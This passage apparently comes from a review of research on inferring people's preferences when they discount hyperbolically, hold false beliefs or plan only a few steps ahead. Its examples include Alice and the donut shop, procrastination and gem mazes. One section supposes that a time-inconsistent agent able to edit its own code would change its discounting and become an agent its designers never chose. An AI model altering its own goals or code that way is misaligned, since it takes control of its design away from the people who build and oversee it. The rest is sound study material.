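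The assistant could hold Alice to her earlier plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that in most situations it is natural to ask how a well-informed person would now want themselves to behave in the future. Strotz was willing to trust people to divide their money between future dates if none of those dates was close. But people can have good reasons to abandon a plan. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. An assistant that kept Alice out of the donut shop would have to tell whether she had changed her mind in a moment of weakness or because she had learned something, such as that the cafe had closed.

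The assistant could instead serve whatever Alice wants at the moment. Strotz also gave an argument for this: it is not rational to follow an old plan that is no longer the best one. In Strotz's view, a person over time is like an endless series of people, and it is unclear why the earliest should rule the rest. But at the start Alice could ask this assistant to block her way to the donuts, and at the door she could ask it to remove the block.

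A helper could serve a person's undiscounted preferences, which Evans and colleagues try to infer. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 12 and a donut 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour a similar standard, which removes the present bias β but keeps the long-run discounting δ. Alice's undiscounted preferences agree with her earlier plan, but the two can differ. If the cafe were 15 steps away, it would be worth about 0.73 to her at the start, less than the 0.90 for the nearest donut. She would plan to have a donut and then have one. An assistant that followed her undiscounted preferences would still send her to the cafe, overruling a choice on which she had never wavered.

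Sometimes all the perspectives agree. Judged from any of the three years, the wine owner does better by waiting for the third year than by drinking the bottle in the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that requiring such agreement, a stricter test than their own, frequently gives the same answer. It can't decide Alice's case, because at the door she prefers the donut. They acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion, and Strotz suspected that the ethical questions were unanswerable. A program that reports someone's undiscounted preferences as what that person "really" wants therefore relies on a moral assumption that no amount of data about the person's choices can confirm.

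### Preferences that go round in a circle

People can also be inconsistent when no delay is involved. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, by the pseudonymous orthonormal (2017), proposed a toy agent made of three parts that vote. Each part ranks all the outcomes. If at least two parts agree on the best available outcome, the agent chooses it. Otherwise, it picks at random.

Suppose the parts rank four dinners as follows:

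| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Fresh pasta | Stale pasta | Soup | Curry |
| Part 2 | Soup | Curry | Fresh pasta | Stale pasta |
| Part 3 | Curry | Fresh pasta | Stale pasta | Soup |

When offered two dishes at a time, the agent chooses fresh pasta over soup, soup over curry, and curry over fresh pasta. Its preferences are *circular*, although each part is consistent. The agent has a definite preference in every pair, so its preferences are complete, unlike those Thornley proposes for machines.

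No utility function fits these choices, since fresh pasta would have to score higher than soup, soup higher than curry, and curry higher than fresh pasta. A learner that assumes softmax choice and sees each of the three pairs equally often will conclude that the dishes are equally good and that the agent chooses at random, although it always makes the same choice from each pair. A learner that has seen only the first two choices will conclude that fresh pasta is the best dish and wrongly predict that the agent will choose it over curry. The inferred preferences therefore depend on which menus the learner sees, so a learner that chooses the menus can influence its own conclusions.

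The mistake can also harm every part of the agent. Suppose the learner sees the agent choose stale pasta over soup, soup over curry, and curry over fresh pasta. It will rank stale pasta first and fresh pasta last, and will serve stale pasta when it could have served fresh, although all three parts prefer fresh. orthonormal suggests testing whether a learner avoids bringing about one outcome when it could bring about another that all the parts prefer. Offering the agent a choice between the two pastas would reveal the error, but a learner confident in its ranking has little reason to do so. Passing would be only a start, since orthonormal considers human brains much harder to interpret than this toy agent.

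### Would anyone build an inconsistent machine?

Few designers would want a machine with circular preferences. If it would pay a little for each swap it prefers, someone could keep offering it swaps around the circle until it ran out of money. Reversed plans are easier to build in by accident.

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares equally about the current step and the next one and ignores everything later. It can stop at any time and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Waiting one more step would always bring a slightly larger reward, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step. Like this agent, many game-playing programs look ahead a fixed number of moves. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in practice, presumably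 because few games reward endless delay.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced similar behaviour in a simulation. Their agent had an exact model of its environment and could either take a reward of 4 at once or follow a longer route to a reward of 1,000 after six steps. At one setting of hyperbolic discounting, it planned at each of 200 steps to take the 4 now and start the long route next. It never started the long route, and collected a total reward of 792 out of a possible 33,000. This happened at only one of the eleven settings they tried. At the others, the agent either always took the small reward or always took the long route, as it had planned. They recorded no reversals with exponential discounting.

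These agents are naive, whereas a sophisticated agent would treat its later selves as opponents in a game. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 now and choose later between two continuations, which it currently values at 5 and 9 in total. By then its weights will have changed and it will pick the continuation it currently values at 5, so it should take the 4. It would give up as much as one unit of value to bind its later self to the other continuation, because it would then get 9 instead of 8.

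An agent whose later selves will weigh the same dates differently has a reason to change them. If it can edit its own code, it could hold them to its current plan by changing how it discounts. This reverses the usual argument that agents protect their goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will keep acting well by its original standards, but they assumed exponential discounting, which rules out this disagreement between selves. *Model-based Utility Functions* concludes that its agent will leave its discounting alone.

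A hyperbolic agent would want to fix its present weights to calendar dates: 1 for today, 1/2 for tomorrow, 1/31 for day 30 and 1/32 for day 31. On day 30 it would then wait for the $110, as planned. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that an agent with fixed weights is consistent, so it would have no further reason of this kind to edit itself. It would also become more patient. Today it counts tomorrow half as much as today, but on day 30 it would count the next day 31/32 as much as that day. Lamont and colleagues describe weights of this shape, called *power discounting*, as an effective way for an agent to discount. Still, the designers would have a more far-sighted machine than the one they built, without having chosen it.

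If the machine can't bind itself, it can follow a plan that none of its later selves has a reason to break. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a plan always exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. The agent that waits forever has two, one in which it would stop at any odd-numbered step, for a reward of 1/2, and one in which it would stop at any even-numbered step, for a reward of 2/3. The theory does not specify how the successive selves should agree on one. Lattimore and Hutter therefore advise designers to use consistent discounting from the start. The discounting doesn't have to be exact, because they also proved that small deviations, such as rounding errors, reduce the agent's reward only slightly.

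## Inferring what people want when they are misinformed and inconsistent

To serve Alice's undiscounted preferences, an assistant must first infer them from behaviour that often goes against them. Suppose the smoker wants to quit but smokes on 19 days out of 20. A learner that assumes softmax choice with α = 1 infers that the smoker values smoking about 2.9 units more than abstaining, and treats the one smoke-free day as the mistake.

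Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman designed a learner that can explain a person's choices by false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences, and that estimates all three together. In their conference slides, Evans and colleagues add that a system able to identify people's biases might also help people overcome them.

### A planner that can go wrong

Their model starts from softmax choice, with an expected utility that covers everything that follows from taking action a in state s:

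EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. An agent's plan therefore depends on how it predicts its own later choices, and this is where time inconsistency enters the model. Evans and colleagues add a delay d, the number of steps between the present and the moment the agent is imagining:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

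The constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts. With k = 0 there is no discounting, and k = 1 gives the hyperbolic formula used for Alice's and Beth's walks. When the agent acts, the delay d is 0. A naive agent predicts its next choice using a delay of d + 1, whereas a sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, because the delay will be 0 when it makes that choice.

Suppose Alice and Beth, at the start, imagine standing at the door of the donut shop four steps away. Alice uses a delay of 4, which makes the cafe worth 1.61 and the donut 0.67. If α is 1 and this is the only choice left, she predicts a 72% chance that she will walk past. Beth resets the delay to 0, so the cafe is worth 3.5 and the donut 6, and she predicts an 8% chance that she will walk past.

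Evans and colleagues allow for ignorance by replacing the known state of the world with probabilities. An agent might be 90% sure that a noodle shop is open. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule when it sees something relevant, and averages expected utility over the possibilities. The agent reasons correctly from what it observes, so its false beliefs come from its initial probabilities or from what it has not yet seen.

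Five things now describe an agent completely:

- its starting beliefs, p
- its utilities, U
- its type, Y, which says whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated
- its discount rate, k
- its noise parameter, α, where a low value means more random choices

### Running the program backwards

Evans and colleagues wrote this agent as a *probabilistic program*, a program that makes random choices and is written in a language that can compute the probability of each result. It consists mainly of two short functions that call each other. One chooses an action, with weights given by the softmax formula. The other calculates an action's expected utility by simulating what happens next, calling the first function to predict the agent's next move. The naive version passes the delay plus one in that call, and changing only that argument to zero gives the sophisticated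 version.

Given the five components, the program yields the probability of any path the agent might take. To go from a path to the components, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(p, U, Y, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | p, U, Y, k, α) × P(p, U, Y, k, α).

It does this for every combination of values on a grid. Each combination is a complete explanation of the behaviour, so a learner that becomes more certain of one component may also revise the others. Adding a new bias to the program doesn't require a new inference method.

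A simple example is the household robot's owner, who drinks decaffeinated coffee because somebody swapped the labels on the jars. Suppose the robot knows about the swap but not whether the owner has noticed. An owner who likes ordinary coffee and hasn't noticed behaves the same way as one who likes decaffeinated coffee and has. The robot starts with even odds on the preference and a 95% chance that the owner hasn't noticed. It also assumes that the owner picks the intended drink nine times in ten. After one cup of decaffeinated coffee, the robot puts the chance that the owner prefers ordinary coffee at 86%, and after many mornings this levels off at 95%. If the robot had started with a 5% chance that the owner hasn't noticed, it would have levelled off at 5%. Watching the owner choose more cups can't distinguish the two explanations, so the robot's conclusion depends on its prior.

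### What a walk to lunch reveals

In their simplest example, Evans and colleagues assume that the agent knows which restaurants are open and that the two donut shops are identical. They use their model to infer from Alice's path that she is either naive or extremely noisy. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut once she reached the shop. With k = 1 and the earlier figures for distances and donuts, the cafe's utility must be between about 3.4 and 10.3 in each of the two steps when she receives it.

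Similarly, Beth would take the detour only if the cafe's value to her fell between two limits. Below the lower limit, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above the upper limit, she could safely take the short road. The upper limit rises as she discounts more steeply, from 10.3 when k is 1 to about 21 when k is 2. A learner that sees only the detour therefore can't tell whether she likes the cafe a lot and discounts steeply, or likes it less and discounts less.

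The detour is more ambiguous if Beth may be misinformed. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer road is closed. Beth may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. If the learner assumes she knew the shop was closed, her path is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. But if it assumes she was nearly certain the shop was open, her path is most probable when she likes noodles a lot, so the learner can find evidence that she likes a food it has never seen her eat.

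A learner that assumes people have full knowledge cannot infer what misinformed people want. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models of people, describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. Such a learner would infer that the person wanted a walk. They also describe someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. This person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), developed models for false beliefs and time inconsistency. It also distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones. Patients who wrongly trust a drug want it in one sense, but a helper that cared about their health would not supply it.

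In the last example in the 2016 paper, the same agent goes to the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The cafe visit is Beth's detour. On one of the donut visits, a road is closed. A sophisticated agent who cannot avoid temptation may go straight for a donut, so that visit is weaker evidence about preferences than it seems. The model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the agent prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vague.

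The two models would therefore send the agent to different restaurants. But a probability of 0.59 is only about three-to-two odds, and Evans and colleagues found that it rises as they lower the prior probability that the agent is very noisy. It would presumably fall if they raised that prior.

### Nine days of putting off a paper

Steinhardt and Evans give a longer example, in which Alice has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last possible day. An agent with consistent preferences and no noise would write it on the first day or never, because a small penalty grows with each day's delay. A learner that assumes such preferences treats each day of waiting as evidence that Alice doesn't care about the paper.

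Hyperbolic discounting explains the delay without assuming that Alice is indifferent. Suppose the work has a value of −1, the finished paper is worth 2.5 a day later, and k is 1. If we ignore the small penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. A naive Alice puts the work off every day until the last day, then does it because 0.25 is better than 0.

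Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's sequence of choices to two learners, one that assumed consistent preferences with random noise and one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days, the first learner assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the cost of writing it. When she wrote it on the last day, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and its estimate returned roughly to where it had begun, so it had learned almost nothing from nine days of behaviour. The learner that allowed for discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

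Better prediction won't always reveal the error. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that infers the real goal but makes small errors about how the person pursues it could easily predict less accurately.

### How people explain the same walks

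Evans and colleagues claimed that their model's inferences are familiar from everyday life, and tested this by asking people to interpret the same paths.

In Experiment 1, 120 people each rated four explanations, from 1 to 3, for either Alice's path or Beth's. All of them had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice and knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants. The explanations for Alice's path were that the donuts had tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts or that the cafe was too far. The explanations for Beth's were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the walk or wanted to try the noodle shop. The explanations based on temptation got the highest average rating for both paths.

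The design favoured that result, because the earlier visits made a simple preference for donuts less plausible and the accurate information ruled out ignorance. But the researchers took the explanations from the most common free-form answers in a pilot study rather than inventing them.

Experiment 2 removed both pieces of background information. People saw a single path, with no history, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, where the noodle shop was now closed. Some suggested that Alice hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, or that she liked the farther one better. Others thought that Beth had been on her way to the noodle shop. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and matched them to settings in the model. For example, an agent counted as falsely believing that the noodle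 shop was open if it gave this a probability above 85%.

False beliefs and preferences now ranked above temptation, both for people and for the model. In the model, temptation scores lower because it produces these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as 3.4 to 10.3 for Alice, whereas the other explanations work for more values. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for each path, but the only remaining category was "other", so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. The contrast with Experiment 1 is more informative, because people drew different conclusions from nearly the same walks depending on what they knew about the walker.

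In Experiment 3, 50 people saw the three visits and judged whether the agent preferred the cafe or the donut shop. The paper reports that 54% chose the cafe, with a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, and compares this with the model's 59%. But 54% of 50 is 27 people, two more than half. For a sample of this size, 7 points is one standard error, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, which gives a range of roughly 40% to 68%. An even split is well within that range, and it is also within the narrower margin the paper reports.

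The comparison is also between two different quantities, one learner's degree of confidence (59%) and the share of people who gave a particular answer (54%). If all 50 people had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the cafe and had reported their best guess, all 50 would have chosen the cafe.

The experiment is evidence against the simplest theory, that people assume a person's most frequent choice is what that person values most. If that theory were right, nearly everyone would have answered "donuts", but about half did not.

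### Human judges as the standard

None of these experiments could show that the model finds people's true preferences. Alice and Beth don't exist, and the researchers drew the paths themselves, so there was no correct answer to check the model or the judges against. The model's agreement with the judges shows that it captures some of how people explain one another's behaviour.

Other research suggests that people already reason in much this way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* describes experiments in which a model that infers preferences from choices matched people's inferences, and in which people did not expect others to be perfect maximisers. People may be good at this because they get a lot of practice, but a model that matches them will also reproduce their mistakes. For example, if the judges assumed that nobody really prefers donuts to a healthy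 lunch, they would rate temptation highly whether or not it was the right explanation.

Evans and colleagues recognised the problem. As priorities for further work, they named more realistic settings and an alternative to human judgments as the standard for evaluating algorithms. The project summary that Kumar reproduced had included plans for tests on real-world data and comparisons with people's own judgments of their preferences. The smoker's own judgment is a better check than a stranger's, although people can be wrong about themselves too.

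More realistic settings need a different way of computing the answer, because the 2016 program tries every combination of values on its grid. If an agent has six utilities, two beliefs, a discount rate and a noise parameter, and each can take ten values, the program must try ten billion combinations for each type of agent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The project improved route quality by 16% to 24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of inverse reinforcement learning. They also describe the field's standard assumption as rational choice disturbed by random shocks, the assumption Evans and colleagues wanted to replace.

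### Learning the false beliefs first

The 2016 model gives every component an independent, uniform prior within limits the researchers chose. As the coffee jars show, the choice of prior can determine the result when a false belief and an unusual preference explain the same behaviour equally well. Researchers can rely less on the prior by watching people whose goal is already known.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer what people want when they have false beliefs about how actions work, such as a driver's mistaken idea of what a car will do on ice. They assume that people choose nearly optimally given what they expect their actions to do. Their algorithm estimates those expectations by observing a person on tasks with known goals, then uses them to work out what the person wants in a new task.

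A single known task isn't enough to infer what a person expects their actions to do. If the person is trying to reach a flag, the algorithm can explain any movement by supposing that they expect every action to lead straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or require the estimated expectations to resemble what is physically possible. In simulations, a standard method learned the wrong rewards from misguided users when it assumed their expectations were accurate, but learned accurate rewards when given the estimated expectations.

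They also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players steer a spacecraft down between two flags. The estimates of how players expected the spacecraft to move explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could then work out where a player was trying to go and substitute the action that would get them there. This kind of test doesn't need human judges, because everybody knows where the spacecraft is supposed to land. Nobody can specify the smoker's goals in advance, so the method is hard to apply to that case.

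Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's expectations stay the same. In Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues' *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the person acts badly at first and improves with experience. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring this person's preferences and shows that none are possible in other cases. People can also have false beliefs about the machine. Gong and Zhang's *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) points out that people who judge a robot's behaviour may misunderstand how its world works, so a robot that takes their feedback at face value can misjudge what they want.

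### Biases that nobody has listed

Even a correct model of someone's discounting may not reveal their undiscounted preferences. With k = 1, a donut worth 10 now and −8 a step later counts for 6 at the door of the donut shop, the same as a donut worth 6 now with no after-effects. Without discounting, the first is worth 2 and the second 6. Observing decisions the person makes farther from the shop can separate the two cases, because four steps away the donuts count for 0.67 and 1.2. But if the person might also like or dislike particular parts of the route, those feelings could cancel the difference.

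Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this problem is general. If every step can have its own reward, even unlimited observations of a naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounter are usually consistent with several reward functions, which imply different best behavior for someone without the bias. Evans and colleagues attach utility to the restaurants, which removes much of the ambiguity but rules out explanations such as enjoying long walks.

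Their learner can also account only for the shortcomings that its programmers thought of. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who keeps forgetting passwords. A learner with no model of forgetting might infer that this person wants to reset them. Later researchers have modelled more shortcomings. *More than Irrational* models people who act sensibly on beliefs that a limited memory has distorted. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use a person's actions to estimate which objects that person tends to overlook.

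*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) presented a method for learning people's biases from data instead of listing them in advance, since people may err in ways nobody has described. The method needed a planner that a neural network could be trained through. This planner was only approximate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. According to the paper, building in a bias is better when researchers already know it.

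## People who plan only a few steps ahead

A chess player can see every piece, know all the rules and want only to win, yet still miss a winning sequence of five moves. This player is *bounded*, meaning that finding the best move takes more time, memory or calculation than the player has. Being bounded differs from being ignorant, because the player has all the facts, and from being inconsistent, because the player's goal never changes.

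A bounded person will usually welcome a better plan, since it serves a goal they already have. But Alice, standing at the door of the donut shop, would still want the donut even after someone reminded her how to get to the cafe.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans and Stuhlmüller with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, distinguishes bounds from biases by the kind of problem people fail at. Bounds cause failures on large problems, because the number of possible plans grows so fast with problem size that any agent, human or machine, will fail on large enough versions. Biases such as time inconsistency cause failures on problems that look trivial for a simple computer program. The book treats this as a working distinction, because many biases may be shortcuts that people use to cope with their bounds.

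### A chest three moves away

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied such limits in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a paper for the 2015 NIPS workshop. Kumar wrote in a grant report that the paper combines several biases and bounds in one short model. The paper also supports Evans's claim that a learner's errors about preferences can grow without limit.

One limited way to plan, called *Monte Carlo* planning, is to judge an action by imagining a number of random futures. Suppose one trip in twenty ends in an accident. Someone who imagines only ten trips has a 60% chance of imagining no accidents, and may set off as if accidents were impossible. A learner that assumes this person weighed every outcome will infer that they don't much mind accidents.

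The paper also models people who plan only a few moves ahead. In an invented example, the household robot watches its owner play a three-move puzzle. The owner can pick up a coin worth 0.1 on each move, or spend the first two moves pushing blocks aside for no reward and open a chest worth 10 on the third. The owner can see the whole board but plans only two moves at a time.

| | Collect coins | Push the blocks |
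|---|---|---|
| Value over two moves | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value over three moves | 0.3 | 10 |

The owner collects coins. A robot that assumes its owner considered all three moves will infer that the chest is worth less than 0.3 to the owner, and so that opening it would barely help them. Even if the chest were worth 1,000, the owner would make the same choice and the robot would draw the same conclusion, so the error has no upper limit.

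Random mistakes hardly explain the choice. With softmax choice and α = 1, an owner who saw all three moves and valued the chest at 10 would start with a coin about once in 16,000 games. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain the choice well either, because with the formula used for Alice and Beth, the chest is still worth 3.3 at the start and the coins about 0.2.

The robot could discover its mistake by pushing the first block itself. The chest would then be two moves away, and the owner would go for it even if each coin were worth 1. No value below 0.3 is consistent with that choice.

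### Short-sighted about rewards or about learning

The book calls the owner in this puzzle *reward-myopic*. Such an agent chooses each action as if time would run out after a fixed number of steps, then plans again. With a limit of five steps, it first plans up to step 5, then up to step 6, and so on. In code that Evans showed in a talk, the planner counts the steps left and stops adding future utility when the count reaches one. Starting the count at two would make a full planner behave like the owner in the puzzle.

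Reward-myopic planning is fast, and it works well when good short-term choices add up to a good long-term result. It fails at tasks like climbing a mountain that gets more exhausting all the way to the summit. Like a naive hyperbolic discounter, a reward-myopic agent keeps revising its plans and mispredicts what it will do later.

An *update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. For example, a visitor to a city knows of one restaurant worth 3. A few blocks away are two others, one worth 5 and one worth 0, and the visitor has to walk up to them to tell which is which. A full planner expects to look at both and eat at the better one, so the trip is worth 5, minus a little for the walk. If reaching the restaurants takes more than the fixed number of steps, an update-myopic visitor assumes that they still won't know which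 is better when they arrive. The trip then seems worth only 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, and the visitor may go to the familiar restaurant instead. A learner that assumes full planning would infer that the visitor likes the familiar restaurant almost as much as the best one, or hates walking.

Both shortcuts can do well on *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. An update-myopic agent that looks only one step ahead still sees the value of trying an unfamiliar option, because a single choice reveals something about it. The book cites evidence that this model fits people's behaviour on simple bandit problems well. A reward-myopic agent that considers only the next payoff will explore only if its choices are partly random. In one of the book's simulations, a noisy agent of this kind made 100 choices between two options and earned close to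 0.5 per choice, the average payoff of the better option.

### Chocolate or champagne

The book also tests how a learner interprets someone who doesn't explore. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The first always gives chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it is champagne. The learner knows all this and that champagne is worth 20 to the agent, but has to infer the value of chocolate, c, after seeing the agent choose chocolate.

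If the agent cares only about the next prize, it compares c with 0.3 × 20 = 6. An agent that plans over n choices also considers that one try would reveal whether it can have champagne every time. Sticking with chocolate is worth nc, while trying the other option first is worth

0.3 × 20n + 0.7 × (n − 1)c.

The full planner therefore sticks with chocolate only if c is more than 6n/(0.3n + 0.7). This threshold is about 9.2 for two choices and 16.2 for ten. It rises toward 20 as the number of choices grows, because exploring gives up one prize but can improve all the later ones.

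In the book's simulations, a learner that assumed full planning inferred a higher value for chocolate as the number of choices grew. A second learner also considered that the agent might be reward-myopic, which could explain the lack of exploration. It started with a 40% probability that the agent looked only one step ahead. As with the swapped coffee labels, the learner's starting assumptions affect how much of the behavior it attributes to a taste for chocolate and how much to short planning.

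The workshop paper also covers procrastination, which involves time inconsistency rather than bounded planning. In the book's version, which resembles the example of Alice's late paper, a learner that assumed optimal planning estimated with two days left that the agent had only a 0.5% chance of doing the work at the last minute. A learner that allowed for naive hyperbolic discounting estimated about 20%. The estimate was no higher because the agent might also be a consistent planner who didn't care, or might discount so steeply that it wouldn't act even on the last day.

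The assumption that people plan optimally isn't always harmful. *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?* describes experiments in which the researchers set the payoffs, so the only preference left to infer was how much each person discounted the future. Some rules of thumb fitted people's decisions better than fully rational planning did, but the researchers found no evidence that assuming rational planning distorted their estimates of how discount rates varied between people. The best-fitting rules were sophisticated, and a learner has little to misinterpret when people's shortcuts lead to nearly optimal choices. In the puzzle and the champagne example, by contrast, someone who plans only a few steps ahead chooses very differently from an optimal planner.

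### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

Some of what looks like inconsistency may come from a limit on how well people can foresee the future. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) studied people who are perfectly patient (they care equally about every date) but find distant events harder to imagine. They compare such a person to a driver who thinks a pothole ahead is small, sees a moment later that it is large, swerves and crashes. The driver crashed after misjudging the pothole, rather than from caring less about a crash that lay in the future.

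In their model, a person imagines an event t periods away and gets a noisy impression of its value, s = u + ε. Here u is the true value, and ε is random noise whose variance grows with t. The person also knows how valuable such events usually are. Suppose that their values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is the impression multiplied by

D(t) = 1/(1 + variance of the noise/σ²).

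If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t, this becomes

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the noise variance added per period divided by σ². (It is unrelated to the α in softmax choice.) This is the hyperbolic formula, although the person has no preference for earlier rewards. If α is 0.1 per month, a holiday worth 10 that is ten months away seems to be worth 5 on average, because the person's impression deserves only half the weight.

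The discount curve is an exact hyperbola only if the variance of the noise grows linearly, but the apparent discount rate falls with distance whenever the variance grows at a steady or slowing rate. Exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

The model differs from ordinary discounting when the usual value isn't zero, because the estimated value of a distant event then moves towards the usual value instead of towards zero. If such events are usually worth 1, one worth 0.5 seems to be worth 0.75 on average when it is ten months away.

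These patient people reverse their plans just as Alice does. With an α of 1 per day, they tend to prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then take the $100 when it becomes available. But they change their minds because they can now see the nearer reward more clearly. They don't want to bind themselves in advance, since this would only stop them from using what they learn.

A demand for commitment can therefore help to distinguish inconsistency from poor foresight. Beth takes a longer road to keep herself away from donuts, and noisy foresight of this kind gives her no reason to do that. But a naive hyperbolic discounter doesn't want commitment either, so Alice's failure to avoid the donut shop could have either cause.

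Gabaix and Laibson point out that people rarely buy commitment for its own sake. Experimenters have found some demand for it, but the demand is mostly weak, and people will pay little or nothing for it. Mortgages do force people to save, but Gabaix and Laibson describe this as a by-product of borrowing. Laibson had argued in 1997 that assets such as houses help people precommit.

Another test is to make the future easier to judge. If poor foresight causes impatience, people should act more patiently when they have experience with the choice or time to think, and less patiently when they are distracted. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people divided unpleasant work between the present and a later date. Those given an hour to consider the decision had a discount rate 16 percentage points lower, although the wait might also have weakened an impulse. They also cite a finding that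 monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting when the same choice resembled foraging.

The two explanations call for different help. If Alice is inconsistent, an assistant has to decide whether her earlier plan should outweigh her later wish. If she merely has poor foresight, her later choice rests on better information, so the assistant would serve her badly by holding her to the plan. It would help her more by telling her early on what each lunch will be like.

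### The goal behind a failed plan

Both kinds of myopia in the book use a fixed cutoff. People also head for places that look promising and work out the rest when they get there. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a learner that models this kind of planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. It can infer what someone wanted even when their plan failed irreversibly.

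One test problem is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key opens only one door. In one example, an agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. A learner that assumes agents always achieve their goals can't explain this path.

The modelled agent starts with a random *search budget*, the number of situations it will examine before acting, which averages about 38 with the main settings. It tends to examine situations that seem close to the goal, taking into account the steps needed to reach them. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan to the last situation it selected, then draws a new budget and plans again. The randomness is mostly in how the agent plans rather than in how it carries out the plan.

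The learner runs this process for many guesses about the agent's goal and plan. After each observed step, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit it, and extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches its end. It therefore doesn't need a complete solution for every possible goal, which standard inverse reinforcement learning requires.

Three-quarters of the way through each path in the maze, the learner ranked the correct gem first 74% of the time. A standard method with softmax noise managed 33%, no better than guessing, because its calculations didn't finish. It also took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for the learner. When the researchers gave the standard method the observed paths in advance, which would be impossible in practice, it reached 80%. On a much smaller taxi problem, the standard method beat the learner without this help, scoring 92% against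 67% at the same point.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer goals from ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The new learner's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average answers, compared with 0.51 for the standard method with advance information. In one path, the agent fetched a key, then turned back for another. At that point, the people's answers and the new learner's probabilities shifted toward a different goal. The standard method's probabilities did not, because it assumes softmax noise, which makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own moves by accident.

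Many of the inefficient paths in the accuracy tests came from the same model of planning that the learner assumed, which gave it an advantage. On paths that five people produced, the learner still ranked the correct goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word puzzle with blocks. But it had only three gems or five words to choose from. A household assistant would have no such list, and many of the goals it saw people pursue would be steps towards other goals.

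### Estimating how far someone thinks

A learner can also estimate a person's planning budget. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer an agent's goals together with a hidden number that controls how long its planning algorithm runs. In the chest example, a robot could watch its owner solve puzzles that need two moves and miss rewards that need three. It would then know that the owner would ignore a chest three moves away whether or not they wanted it.

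Even so, researchers usually model a decision-maker who is short of time by adding a random number to the value of each option, as Benavoli and colleagues describe. This model is a poor fit for the puzzle's owner, who makes the same large mistake every time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem in language models, inferring what a model prefers from its choices in games that can last several rounds. The value of a move depends on what the partner will do and what happens in later rounds, so the same preferences can give a move different values under different assumptions about how the model plans.

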